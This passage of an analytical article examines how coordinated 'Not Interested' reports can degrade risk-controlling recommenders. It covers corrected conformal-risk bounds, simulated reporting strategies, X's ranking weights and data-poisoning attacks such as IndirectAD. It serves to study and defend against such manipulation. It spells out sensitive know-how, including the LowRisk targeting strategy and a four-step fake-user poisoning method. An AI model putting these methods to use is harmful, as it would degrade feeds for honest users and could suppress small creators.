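Poor coordination also matters less when the target is an average. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood the instructions and used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. By contrast, a member who reports the wrong video still uses up budget if that video stays on the list. If 40% of the 40 members forget to report anything, the group uses 2.4 instead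 of 4.0, so the loss is proportional to the number of missing members.

The same goes for groups with different aims. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups and limited data, with a separate bound on each group's success. In a classifier, one group's signal can interfere with another's. Under a shared threshold, however, a group that reports football videos and a group that reports cooking videos draw on the same risk budget, so they help each other push λ up even if neither knows about the other.

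### The published bound and a correction

De Toni and colleagues express the group's effect as an upper limit on what honest users will experience. Their Theorem 1 states:

E[risk of next honest user] ≤ max{0, α − K·r_adv/(Q + 1)}

Here r_adv is the group risk at the threshold the platform chose. The limit decreases in proportion to the number of members. A corollary covers members who report everything on their lists, for whom r_adv is 1:

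E[risk of next honest user] ≤ max{0, α − K/(Q + 1)}

In the worked example, this limit is zero for ten or more members, but that does not mean honest users would see no unwanted videos. Under the rule, the platform could never choose a threshold that leaves ten members with a risk of 1, because they would exceed the budget on their own. It would have to raise λ until enough of their reported items were gone, and r_adv would then no longer be 1.

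The theorem's proof also uses the wrong denominator. De Toni and colleagues calculate the honest users' average risk by dividing their summed risk by Q, although only Q − K of the calibration users are honest. In effect, this counts the group's K members a second time, as honest users who report nothing. The resulting average is too low, so the guarantee for honest users does not follow.

The correction is derived here and is not a published result. It applies the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues to the honest users alone, with the same conditions on every user's risk. Only the honest calibration users and the next honest user need to be exchangeable. The correction adds one assumption, that the group chooses its reports without knowing those users' records.

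Moving the group's share of the budget to the right side of the rule gives:

honest users' summed risk + 1 ≤ α(Q + 1) − K·r_adv

There are Q − K honest calibration users, or Q − K + 1 people with the next honest user. Dividing both sides by that number turns the left side into the average that Angelopoulos and colleagues use, with a new target on the right. Their argument then gives:

E[risk of next honest user] ≤ (α(Q + 1) − K·r_adv) / (Q − K + 1)

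This remains true if r_adv changes with λ, as long as r_adv stands for its expected value at the chosen threshold. The proof compares that threshold with the one the platform would choose if it already knew the next honest user's reports. The second threshold is never stricter, so the group uses at least as much budget there. Using r_adv at the chosen threshold can therefore only make the limit more generous.

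If the published limit is above zero, the corrected limit is the published limit multiplied by (Q + 1)/(Q − K + 1). With K = 40 group members among Q = 4,000 users, the factor is 1.0101.

| Group risk r_adv | Limit in Theorem 1 | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0250% | 0.0253% |
| 0.10 | 0.1250% | 0.1263% |
| 0.00225 (equal to α) | 0.2228% | 0.2250% |
| 0 | 0.2250% | 0.2273% |

For a group that reports heavily, the correction changes almost nothing, and De Toni and colleagues' conclusion still holds. The limit for honest users is far below α, and the filter is much stricter than those users need. The correction matters when the group's members report at a rate below α, because the corrected limit is then above the 0.225% that the platform promised.

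### What silent accounts can do

Coordinated accounts that never report are an exception to De Toni and colleagues' claim that coordinated behaviour "can only strengthen" the guarantee. These accounts use none of the budget but still count as users, so the average risk for honest users can exceed the target while the average over everyone stays within it. The guarantee still holds for a next user drawn at random from honest users and group members together, but not for honest users on their own.

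The corrected limit can be above α when the actual risk is not, because the allowance for the next user usually keeps the risk below the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues' lower limit on expected risk can prove a breach when applied to the honest users alone. There it equals the corrected limit minus 2/(Q − K + 1), and it requires an unfiltered risk above the target in addition to its usual conditions. If the group's members are silent, the expected risk of honest users is then certain to exceed α once K is greater than 2/α, which takes 889 silent accounts for α = 0.225%. At a group share of 1%, the platform would need about 90,000 calibration users for the breach to be certain, and the corrected limit would still be only about 1% above α.

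Staying silent has little effect because α is so close to zero. A silent member is only 0.00225 below the target, while a member who reports 2 of 20 items is almost 0.1 above it, so one such member cancels out about 43 silent ones. Silence has even less effect if the platform recalculates α as a percentage of the risk it measures, because the silent accounts lower the measured risk and therefore α, which brings the honest users' limit back to 0.225%.

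Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, found a similar asymmetry in conformal prediction, which conformal risk control generalises. Conformal prediction produces a range of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Clarkson and colleagues assumed that a share ε of the calibration data comes from a different source, and measured how often the ranges contained the true answer for clean new cases. If the contaminating errors tend to be larger than the clean ones, the ranges become wider than necessary but still contain the true answer at least as often as promised. If the contaminating errors tend to be smaller, this is not guaranteed. In their simulations, the ranges went from containing the answer too often to too rarely at about the point where the contaminating errors became smaller than the clean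 ones.

Contaminating a fraction ε of the data can provably lower the probability that a range contains the true answer by at most ε, and raise it by at most ε plus a small term for sample size. If 1% of the data is contaminated, a 90% range still contains the true answer at least 89% of the time. Similarly, a group that makes up 1% of a recommender's calibration users can use at most about one percentage point of average risk. But that is more than four times a target of 0.225%, so the same amount of contamination that barely affects a 90% range can use up the whole budget for rare reports.

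Silent members would be very hard to identify because most honest users do not report anything either. But a group would need 364 silent accounts among the 4,000 calibration users, or about 9% of the platform, to raise the honest users' limit by 10%.

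## Which videos the group reports and how much damage it did in simulation

Accounts that report nothing barely move the threshold, so a group that wants to change other people's feeds has to report videos and choose which ones. In a 2026 simulation by De Toni and colleagues, the best way of choosing videos produced about ten times as much measured risk as simpler ways did for the same number of reports, at least when members reported little. But it depends on risk scores that the platform hides.

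### Why the safest-looking videos make the best targets

Reports on videos with low risk scores use up budget the longest, because the filter removes those videos last. This order also helps the group because, as λ rises, the filter removes the videos around the reported ones, and the reported ones make up a growing share of what is left.

Suppose a member has 100 videos on record and reports ten of them. The table below compares reporting the ten with the lowest risk scores to reporting ten at random. It assumes that lists have 20 places, that the ranker's order is unrelated to risk, and that repeated safe items appear only when there are too few new videos.

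| New videos that pass the filter | Repeated safe items in the list | Member's risk if they reported the ten lowest scores | Member's risk if they reported ten at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 40 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 15 | 25% | 2.5% |

The random reporter's risk stays at 10%, then falls as repeats come in. The other member's risk rises to five times their reporting rate and is ten times the random reporter's by the time only ten new videos pass.

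The rise also violates the guarantee's condition that risk must not increase with λ. The usual adjustment counts each user's highest risk at a given setting or any stricter one, so the member in the example would count as having 50% risk even when the filter removes nothing. A platform that applies this adjustment would therefore give this kind of group more influence.

### Five ways of choosing what to report

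De Toni and colleagues call the strategy of reporting the lowest scores LowRisk. With n for the number of videos shown to member u, it is:

LowRisk(γ) = the ⌈γ · n⌉ videos with the lowest risk scores r(i,u)

The brackets mean that the number is rounded up to a whole video. The researchers compared this strategy with four others.

| Strategy | What each member reports | What members need to know |
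|---|---|---|
| LowRisk | The share γ of their videos with the lowest risk scores | The platform's hidden risk scores |
| Likes | The share γ with the most likes | The number of likes on each video |
| TopRanker | The share γ that the ranker places highest | The order of their recommendations |
| Tag | Every video with an agreed tag | The tag of each video |
| Random | A share γ chosen at random | Nothing |

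Likes, TopRanker and Tag are ways to guess, from what a user can see, which videos have low risk scores. People may object less often to a video that many others liked, so the model may give it a low score. The same may be true of videos in popular categories. Tag has no reporting rate of its own, because the number of reports depends on how common the tag is. Random is the benchmark.

The case for TopRanker is weaker. De Toni and colleagues suggest that reporting highly ranked videos could delay their removal, but the filter uses only risk scores, not rank. A better argument is that a report counts only if the video is in the rebuilt top 20, where a highly ranked video will be for as long as it passes the filter.

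LowRisk is a worst case, since ordinary users can't see the risk scores. A single leaked list of "safe" videos would not be enough, because the score r(i,u) is specific to each user and every member would need a separate list. De Toni and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers built a copy of a recommender by querying it, and argue that an organised group might estimate the scores in the same way. That would be harder here than for an ordinary recommender. A feed shows the ranker's order directly, but it shows only that a video's risk score was low enough to pass the filter.

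### How the simulation worked

The researchers reused the calibration and test data from their 2025 experiment on Kuaishou. They also reused its pretrained LightGCL model for the risk scores, without retraining anything. They drew a random group from about 4,000 calibration users, replaced its members' feedback with reports chosen by one of the five strategies, and recalculated λ. They then measured recommendation quality for honest users in the test data. Each recommendation list had 20 places, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

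Group shares in the published plots range from 0.1% to 1%, or about four to 40 members. The reporting rate was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. For Tag, the researchers used the three most common tags in the data, which are listed in KuaiRand only as the numbers 39, 34 and 67.

To reach a rate of 10%, the median user in the 2025 analysis would have to press the button about 460 times a month, or 15 times a day.

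Rounding up raises the lowest reporting rate, 0.1%, for members with fewer than 1,000 videos on record. Each of them still reports one video, so someone with 100 videos reports 1% of them. The calibration data contain only about 100 viewings per user on average. If members choose from those viewings, many of them report at several times the stated rate.

The simulated members had the viewing histories of real Kuaishou users, but De Toni and colleagues note that the data lack Kuaishou's ranking scores and the order in which it recommended videos. TopRanker therefore uses the order from the researchers' own ranker. The members had also seen these videos on ordinary Kuaishou, which did not use a risk-controlling filter.

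### Which strategies kept the group's risk high

Before measuring any damage, the researchers fixed the group at 1% of calibration users and plotted its average risk at every threshold λ from 0 to 1. Under all five strategies, this risk stayed fairly high until λ reached about 0.75. At that setting, the filter removes every video with a risk score above 0.25. Scores averaged about 0.6 in the two sets of videos mentioned earlier, so the filter would already have removed most videos like those.

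The group achieved the highest risk with LowRisk at all three reporting rates. With the same number of reports, Likes and TopRanker produced roughly a tenth as much risk, which was not much better than choosing videos at random (Random). Likes did slightly better than TopRanker and Random at reporting rates of 0.1% and 1%.

De Toni and colleagues offer two explanations. The videos the ranker scores highest do not always have the lowest risk scores, so the filter may remove them early. On Kuaishou, the number of likes may also be a poor indicator of how unwelcome a video is. They add that their LightGCL model was trained only on which users watched which videos, with no information about the videos themselves. On a platform whose risk model does use popularity, the Likes strategy could come closer to LowRisk.

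Tag gave the group about as much risk as LowRisk did at a reporting rate of 0.1%, but it needed about a hundred times as many reports. Tag 34 alone covered around 10% of the videos shown to members. When the other strategies also reached a reporting rate of 10%, they gave the group about as much risk as Tag. This suggests that a group without access to the scores makes up for poor choices mainly by reporting more videos.

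### Converting the results into points

To compare groups of different sizes, De Toni and colleagues divide the loss in quality by the group's share of the calibration users:

Reduction(β) = (m(0) − m(β)) / β

Here m is nDCG@20 or Recall@20 for honest users, m(0) is its value without a group, and m(β) is its value with one. Both values come from the risk-controlling recommender at the same risk target, so the measure excludes any quality loss the filter causes without an attack. The target in these tests was 25% less unwanted content.

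A Reduction of 0 means the group had no effect, and a Reduction of 1 means that a 1% group lowered the score by 0.01. The researchers call anything above 1 disproportionate, but a tiny group can exceed 1 while doing almost no harm. Multiplying the Reduction by β gives the drop in points on the original scale from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | Group share β | Reporting rate γ | Reduction in nDCG@20 | Drop in nDCG@20 | Reduction in Recall@20 | Drop in Recall@20 |
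|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowRisk | 0.1% (about 4 members) | 0.1% | up to 5 | up to 0.005 | up to 20 | up to 0.02 |
| LowRisk | 0.2% (about 8 members) | 10% | 40 to 50 | 0.08 to 0.10 | 300 | 0.60 |
| Likes | 0.2% (about 8 members) | 10% | 10 | 0.02 | 40 to 50 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

The ranges in the table reflect rounding. For example, De Toni and colleagues give the highest Reduction in nDCG as 40, which corresponds to a drop of 0.08 for a group of 0.2%, but they describe the loss at that size as about 10%.

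Four members who report very little therefore have a Reduction of 5, yet they lower nDCG by only 0.005, which no user would notice. Eight members who report 10% of their videos do far more damage. If they use LowRisk, Recall drops by 0.60, so the lists lose more than half of the videos honest users wanted.

These examples also show how to read the study's headline result, that a group of 1% can cause "up to a 20% degradation in nDCG". The researchers write 60% for a drop of 0.60 in Recall, so their percentages are points on the 0-to-1 scale, not shares of the starting score. If the 20% follows the same convention, about 40 members lowered nDCG by about 0.20. The relative loss is larger unless the starting score was 1. For example, a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 is a loss of a quarter.

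Damage grows more slowly than the group. A group of forty is five times the size of a group of eight but causes only about twice the loss in nDCG. For Recall, a Reduction of 300 is impossible in a 1% group, since the score would have to fall by 3 on a scale that ends at 1. Some levelling-off is to be expected because, once λ is high enough to remove the videos that the group reported, additional members who report similar videos can't do much more damage.

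### Why so few members were enough

The loss from eight members is larger than the simplest budget calculation would predict. In the earlier worked example, also with 4,000 calibration users and a target of 25%, the budget left after the allowance was 8.0. Eight members with a risk of 0.1 each would use only 0.8, a tenth of that budget.

The growing concentration of reports in members' lists could explain part of the difference. LightGCL's scores predict reports poorly, so the filter may have to remove a large number of videos before honest users' risk drops by 25%. By then, a LowRisk member's list could look like the middle rows of the first table, with a risk of 50%. Eight such members would use 4.0, half the budget. This is a calculation from the design, and the published results do not break the effect down this way.

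The worked example also assumed that honest users report 0.30% of an unfiltered list. If the figure in the simulation was lower, the budget was smaller and each member used a larger share of it.

### What the simpler strategies achieved

Without the hidden scores, a group that reported 0.1% of its videos caused no appreciable loss of quality. When it reported 10%, every strategy did visible damage, with Reductions of up to 10 for nDCG and 40 for Recall. For a group of eight, those maximums come to about 0.02 for nDCG and 0.08 for Recall.

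Even if the Reduction stayed at its peak of 10 for a group of 1%, nDCG would drop by 0.10, half the headline figure. The headline figure of 20% comes from LowRisk, which requires more knowledge of the system than any other strategy. The study's abstract gives this figure just before it describes simple strategies that need "little to no knowledge" of the algorithm, so a reader could easily attribute it to them.

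De Toni and colleagues argue that small losses can still matter commercially, citing a case at eBay in which a 2–3% rise in click-through rate accompanied a 6% rise in revenue. The comparison is loose, because clicks on a live shopping site and nDCG on old viewing logs measure different things. The simulation doesn't show whether a drop of 0.02 would be costly for a platform or make no difference.

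### Familiar videos in place of new ones

The damage comes mainly from the repeated safe items that fill the gaps. When 40 LowRisk members each reported 10% of their videos, up to 80% of recommendations (16 in a list of 20) were videos the user had already seen, compared with 2.6% in the original Kuaishou logs. The risk-controlling design causes part of this increase because it shows some repeats even without an attack, but every strategy in the study pushed the share higher.

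At the same time, honest users saw far fewer unwanted videos than the target level. A platform that monitored only its safety figures would conclude that the filter was working better than planned. It would also have to monitor repetition or recommendation quality to notice the problem.

The choice of test data exaggerates how much repeats hurt Recall. In the 2025 experiment, De Toni and colleagues excluded every test video from the pool of possible repeats, and the 2026 study uses the same split. If the videos a user "wanted" are those in the test data, a repeat can never count as one of them, even if the user would enjoy seeing it again. A list of 20 videos with 16 repeats can therefore contain at most four hits. This may be one reason why Recall fell so much further than nDCG.

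Users surely welcome some repeats, since people on Kuaishou watched them for much longer. A drop of 0.60 in Recall therefore overstates how much worse the feed would seem to a user, though few people would want four-fifths of their feed to be repeats.

### How far the results carry over

The simulation probably had very few new videos to recommend to each user, whereas Kuaishou has a vast supply. Recall dropped by 0.60, so it must have started at 0.60 or higher. A recommender that chose 20 videos from all 117,695 in the data would hardly ever find 60% of the ones a user wanted. The test presumably ranked only the videos in each user's own log, which are also the only ones with data on whether that user would report them.

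The number of videos available matters for the 80% figure. If only 5% of videos pass the filter, a log of 100 leaves five new videos, and repeats have to fill the other 15 places in the list. A catalogue of ten million would leave 500,000, so a live platform could fill the whole list with new videos that score as low-risk, though many might not interest the user. Honest users would then lose relevance more than novelty, and the loss could be smaller or larger than in the simulation.

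The data probably also make the attack look harder than it would be, because the calibration users all come from the 29% of people who had reported at least one video. A platform that calibrates on everyone would include the other 71%, whose risk is zero. In the worked example, average risk would fall from 0.30% to about 0.087%. A 25% cut would then leave a budget of about 1.6 after the allowance, down from 8.0. Sixteen members with a risk of 0.1 each could use that up, compared with 80 originally.

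The simulation doesn't model how the platform or its users would react to the attack. A real platform might retrain its models, remove suspicious accounts or recalculate its risk target, and it might process reports with a delay. Honest users who grew tired of repeated videos could leave or start reporting them, and group members would sometimes forget to report. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that delays, interface design and differences between users could change the results substantially. They suggest testing the attack with real people, for example through browser extensions that let volunteers interact with a working risk-controlling recommender.

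All the results come from one month of data from one app, with one risk model. LightGCL needed fewer repeats than the other three models in the 2025 tests, and the attack could well cause more repetition with one of the other three. The small groups also add some uncertainty, because much depends on which four members are drawn at random, and dividing by a β of 0.001 multiplies any chance difference in nDCG by a thousand.

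No independent team has published a replication, although the code and data are public. The closest later work is *CoSimRec* (2026), which simulates how far coordinated content spreads when a recommender learns from users' responses to its own recommendations. The original 2026 study does not include that feedback loop. But the attackers in *CoSimRec* create fake profiles to promote chosen films, and its stress test uses fake-profile ratios of 5% to 30%, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of 40 people pressing "Not Interested".

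Yambda-500m, the music dataset in the extended version of the 2025 paper, would be a natural second test. *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations* describes how well the filter worked on that dataset but mentions no attack. People often replay songs, so a group that filled listeners' recommendations with familiar music might do less harm than one that filled a video feed with familiar videos.

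## Whether a group can suppress a chosen creator or topic

The simulated groups described so far made feeds worse for everyone. Many real campaigns have a narrower aim, such as silencing one creator or making one topic hard to find. De Toni and colleagues tested whether a group could do this with "Not Interested" reports in the risk-controlling recommender and found it could not.

The researchers chose tag 34, which covers about 10% of the videos shown to group members. One simulated group reported every video with this tag, while another reported the same share of videos at random. The researchers then measured the tag's exposure, meaning the probability that a video with the tag appears in an honest user's top 20. They did this for groups of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the calibration users, and for targets from no reduction in unwanted content to complete removal.

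Videos with tag 34 lost about as much exposure from random reports as from reports aimed at the tag. The two results differed by a few percentage points at most, and De Toni and colleagues saw no appreciable difference for any group size. The attack made these videos rarer only because it made the filter stricter, which reduces exposure for many kinds of video.

### Why reports on a topic miss it

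The simulated platform does not retrain its risk model, so reports affect other users only through λ. For each user, the filter therefore removes videos from the highest risk score down, whatever the group reported. To remove a creator whose videos score 0.05, a group has to push λ above 0.95, which also removes every video with a higher score.

An attack can backfire. Suppose politics videos have a risk score of 0.20, cooking videos 0.10 and football videos 0.05, and a group that hates football reports every football video it sees. As λ rises, the filter removes politics first, then cooking. If the group is large enough to get cooking removed but too small to push λ past 0.95, football is the only one of the three topics left in people's feeds. Football's low scores make the group's reports count for longer, as in the LowRisk strategy, but they also protect football from the filter.

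De Toni and colleagues explain their result by saying that risk depends on how many items in a list a user reported, not on which ones. This is slightly too simple, because the risk scores of the reported videos affect how far λ rises. But a higher λ still can't single out the topic the group reported.

A single creator is an even harder target than a topic. Suppose one creator's videos fill one place in every 1,000 in members' lists, and the members report nothing else. Each member then has an average risk of 0.001. In the earlier worked example, 40 such members would use 0.04 of the 8.0 budget left after the allowance. Forty average honest users would use 0.12 before any filtering, so the group would put less pressure on the threshold than the same number of honest users. The simulation did not include an attack on one creator, but this result follows from the formula.

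### Some topics lose more than others

The filter can treat topics unequally even when nobody is attacking it. In an appendix, De Toni and colleagues compare two tags, 54 and 23, whose videos users reported about equally often, roughly 0.2% of the time. When the filter aimed to cut unwanted content by 50%, tag 54's exposure hardly changed, while tag 23 lost nearly 30% of its exposure. This pair is not typical, since many other tags had losses similar to one another.

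The researchers attribute the gap to the risk model, which gave the two tags different score distributions. A tag's losses depend on how many of its videos score above the cut-off of 1 − λ, which the average score does not show. The averages would have suggested the opposite result, because tag 23 had the lower one, 0.576 compared with 0.604.

In the invented example below, every video in topic A scores 0.60. Half the videos in topic B score 0.95 and the other half score 0.20, for an average of 0.575.

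| Threshold λ | Highest risk score that passes | Topic A videos kept | Topic B videos kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | All | All |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | All | Half |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | None | Half |

At 0.10, only topic B loses anything, although its average is lower. At 0.50, topic A disappears. So the topic that loses more can change as the filter gets stricter.

The evidence that users objected equally to tags 54 and 23 is weak. The researchers plotted 957 scores for tag 54 and 1,682 for tag 23. If each score stands for one viewing, a rate of 0.2% means about two reports for tag 54 and three for tag 23. With so few reports, the true rates could be quite different, and the model's different treatment of the tags may have been justified.

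The appendix involves no coordinated group, but its results suggest that a general attack would hurt some topics more than others. A group that raises λ moves the platform to the stricter settings at which a tag like 23 loses exposure. In the worked example, 40 members who each reported 2 of 20 items forced the filter to remove two thirds of the items honest users would report, up from one third. That increase could take a platform with a fairly mild target past the level at which tag 23 lost nearly 30%.

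The group still could not choose which topic to suppress. It would succeed only if the risk model already gave its target high scores. Members might learn whether it does by watching which topics disappear from their own feeds when the filter gets stricter.

New creators would probably also lose more exposure than established ones. As λ rises, safe videos that people have already watched take up more of each list, and a creator who has just joined has no such videos. This is another inference, since De Toni and colleagues did not measure exposure by creator.

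### When a platform keeps a score for each account

A group can aim much better if the platform adds up negative feedback separately for each account or item. Twitter, now called X, faced this accusation soon after it published the code of its recommendation algorithm on 31 March 2023. By 11 April, NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, had analysed an entry about it, CVE-2023-29218. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of security flaws.)

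According to the entry, a group could lower an account's reputation score by agreeing to unfollow, mute, block or flag it, and people did this in March and April 2023. The entry classes the attack as a denial of service, a term more often used for knocking a website offline. The attack's severity is rated 7.5 out of 10, based on the assessment that it is easy to carry out over the internet, needs no special access and seriously damages availability.

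In June 2023, the database marked the entry as disputed. Twitter accepted that muting, blocking and flagging accounts affects ranking, but maintained that this was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

The entry is weak evidence of a real campaign. It does not give the number of accounts involved, the names of any targets or how much reach they lost. Pressing "Not interested" is also not among the actions it lists, although these are only examples.

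Exploiting this mechanism takes far fewer people than attacking a shared threshold, where the group's share of all users matters. If a small account normally gets 20 blocks a month, 40 people can triple that number, however many users the platform has.

Campaigns in online stores are better documented. De Toni and colleagues mention review bombing on Steam, a computer game store, where players coordinate negative reviews after a controversy or to protest a policy. In 2017, players did this to the game *Firewatch* after its developer made a copyright claim against the YouTuber PewDiePie, who had used a racist slur during a live stream. Each negative review counted against *Firewatch* alone, so the players did not risk harming another game by mistake.

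People also try to reduce a post's reach without sending negative feedback. De Toni and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who share screenshots of harmful posts to avoid engaging with the originals. This denies the original posts replies and shares that could help them spread.

### What X's weights measure

In August 2026, X published more of its code. The release included the weights for different signals and made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today listed the main weights that month. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, gave newer values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in early December.

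| Predicted reaction | Weight in August | Same weight in likes | Weight in December | Same weight in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-violation flag | −234 | 468 | −234 | 331 |
| Mute | −59 | 118 | −58.8 | 83 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 86 | −55.72 | 79 |
| Block | −31 | 62 | −31.2 | 44 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |

"Not interested" now counts for slightly less compared with a like than it did in August. Mick describes it as carrying a larger penalty than before, and its weight did rise, but the weight of a like rose faster.

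These weights are easy to misread as penalties that a post collects each time someone presses a button. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a 2026 walk-through of the August code, explains that X multiplies them by predictions about the person who is looking at the feed:

score(i,u) = Σ wₐ · pₐ(i,u)

Here pₐ(i,u) is the predicted probability that user u will respond to post i with action a, and wₐ is the weight of that action. X makes about sixty of these predictions for each post. The formula does not count flags or likes, contrary to the claim people had spread that one flag cancels 468 likes. According to X's documentation, as quoted by the social media scheduling service PostEverywhere, the weights "do not scale the raw engagement counts". The negative weights are so large partly because people rarely take the corresponding actions, so the predicted probabilities are tiny.

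For example, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of pressing "Not interested". With the August weights, and ignoring all other reactions, the score is 0.5 × 0.10 − 43 × 0.001, or 0.007. If the chance of "Not interested" rises by 0.1 percentage points, to 0.2%, the score falls to −0.036, and X places the post below every post with a score of zero or higher.

Social Media Today concludes that these penalties affect only the viewer in question, not a post's wider reach. That is a fair description of the formula, because each person's feed depends on their own predicted reactions. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still matter in parts of the system outside the formula, such as training and moderation.

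X attaches moderation labels to some accounts and posts, which can limit their reach, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X has kept private the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public code whether a burst of rule-violation flags makes a label more likely.

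### How reports can reach other users through training

A model can learn to predict who will press "Not interested" only from records of people who did. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute about the 2023 code, explained that Twitter's models used users' past engagement to learn how to rank tweets. X's current model predicts the same kinds of reaction, so one user's reports can very likely change the predictions for others, even though the ranking formula has no term for other users' reports.

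The size of this effect is unknown. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says the data behind the AI that fills the feed are unclear. That is a serious gap, because Narayanan argues that data matter much more than code. Two models with different designs but the same training data usually behave more alike than two with the same design but different data.

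Research on data poisoning gives some idea of how few accounts could be enough. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tested an attack that promotes an item by adding fake users to the training data. The attackers do not know how the recommender works, but they have part of its data or similar public data. They proceed in four steps:

1. They train their own recommender on the data they have.
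2. They briefly try to promote each candidate item in this copy and pick the one that responds best, the trigger item.
3. They create fake users whose histories contain both the trigger item and the target, the item they really want to promote.
4. They adjust the fake histories and retrain the copy, over and over, so that it recommends both items more widely.

The attack exploits how recommenders learn from items that appear together. If many users are open to the trigger item and the data link it to the target, the model starts to recommend the target to those users too.

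Mao and colleagues tried this on four public datasets and three types of recommender. They measured the share of targeted users whose top 20 recommendations included the promoted item. The results below are for WRMF, a recommender that represents users and items as lists of numbers and multiplies them to predict preferences.

| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
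| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon art supplies | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

The fake users in these tests equal about 0.1% of the half of each dataset that the attackers used to design the attack. On the books data, halving the number of fake users to five still let the promoted book reach 0.38% of targeted users.

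The absolute effects are small. Every result for the books data is a multiple of about 0.095%, which would fit a target group of about 1,050 people. If so, ten fake users got the book into the lists of 12 people, and five got it into the lists of four. On the film data, the results with no attack differed by almost half a percentage point between the two sets of tests. That is more than the apparent 0.38-point gain from a single fake user, so the gain may be due to chance.

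The attackers' own copy was also a WRMF model, but the attack was not always weaker against other designs. On the art supplies data, the same nine accounts reached 0.78% of targeted users against Mult-VAE, a neural network recommender, but only 0.11% against ItemAE, which is also a neural network recommender. On the Steam data, the attack did slightly better against both than against WRMF.

IndirectAD promotes items, and its tests do not show whether a similar method could suppress one. Mao and colleagues note that in older attacks, fake users could push an item down by giving it the lowest ratings. A group that only presses "Not Interested" can't invent whole histories, but a model could also generalise from a few linked reports. If several football fans report the same football creator, the model may learn that other football fans are likely to object to that creator.

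This estimate is illustrative, not a published result. Suppose a small creator's videos have 10,000 views and 20 reports, a rate of 0.2%. If 40 group members each watch one video and report it, the rate rises to about 0.6%. If a model's predicted report rate rose by the same amount, X's August weights would lower the score of each of the creator's posts by about 0.17. The predicted chance of a like would have to rise by about 34 percentage points to offset that.

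If a creator has 10 million views and 20,000 reports, another 40 reports would have no visible effect. The group's best targets would therefore be small creators, who are nearly impossible to single out through a shared threshold. A real model would probably reflect only part of the increase, since it also learns from similar creators and each viewer's own history.

The same route could undo the negative result for tag 34. That result depends on a fixed risk model, but a live platform would retrain its model from time to time. If a group reported one creator until the retrained model raised the risk score of that creator's videos from 0.05 to 0.15 for most users, the filter would remove the videos at a threshold of 0.90 without any change in λ.

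The rest of the feed might recover. Once the filter has removed the creator's videos from members' lists, the group's reports no longer use the risk budget, and the next calibration could lower λ again. Honest users would get most of their usual videos back, but the creator would stay hidden for as long as the risk score stayed high. De Toni and colleagues did not test this kind of targeted attack. A platform would have more trouble noticing it than a general attack, because neither the average risk nor the overall quality of recommendations would change much.

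## Setting a separate threshold for each user

A group can move a shared threshold because everyone's reports go into the same average. De Toni and colleagues (2026) propose that the platform calculate a separate threshold for each user from only that user's history. A false report then makes the filter stricter only for the person who sent it.

In the earlier example with Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, a target of 0.30 led to a shared threshold of 0.90. With separate thresholds, and leaving out the allowance for the next case, Ana would still need 0.90 but the other three could stay at 0.80. Replacing Dev with Eva raised the shared threshold to 0.95. With separate thresholds, Eva gets 0.90 and nothing changes for Ana, Ben or Carla. Most of the people Hong interviewed thought the button worked this way.

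### The test against LowRisk

De Toni and colleagues tested separate thresholds on the same Kuaishou data, with 1% of calibration users acting as a coordinated group. The group used LowRisk, the most damaging strategy, at reporting rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. For honest users, separate thresholds raised nDCG@20 by up to 0.3 and Recall@20 by up to 0.4 compared with the shared threshold under the same attack. Lists contained about 99% fewer repeated items, and the filter removed or replaced only about 1.5 of the 20 videos on average. Both systems met their targets for unwanted content. The advantage grew as the target became stricter and the attack became stronger.

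Some of this gain is probably unrelated to the attack. Separate thresholds also keep honest heavy reporters from influencing the lists of people who rarely report, which would improve those lists even without a coordinated group. Separating the two effects would require comparing both systems without a group, and the researchers do not report that comparison.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. A LowRisk group of only eight members lowered Recall by 0.60. If 40 members lower it by at least as much, a gain of 0.4 would leave Recall at least 0.2 below its level before the attack. That loss is surprisingly large for a filter that changes 1.5 videos per list.

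### How much history one person needs

The rule for a single user is the same as the shared rule, except that all Q_u cases in the calibration set come from user u. The allowance for the next case is 1/(Q_u + 1), which by itself exceeds α when Q_u is too small. No threshold can pass until the user has at least 1/α − 1 cases, even if they have never reported anything. For α = 0.225%, that is 444 lists, or 8,880 videos at 20 per list. The median user in the 2025 analysis, which covered only people who had reported something, watched 4,623 videos in a month and would need about 58 days to watch that many.

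With only 444 lists, the filter also has to remove every video the user reported, because the allowance takes up almost the whole budget. Suppose someone reports 0.30% of an unfiltered feed, so a target of 0.225% is a 25% cut. To meet that target by removing only half of the reported videos, the platform would need 1,331 lists from this person, almost six months of viewing for the median user. Removing only a quarter would meet the target only with an unlimited history.

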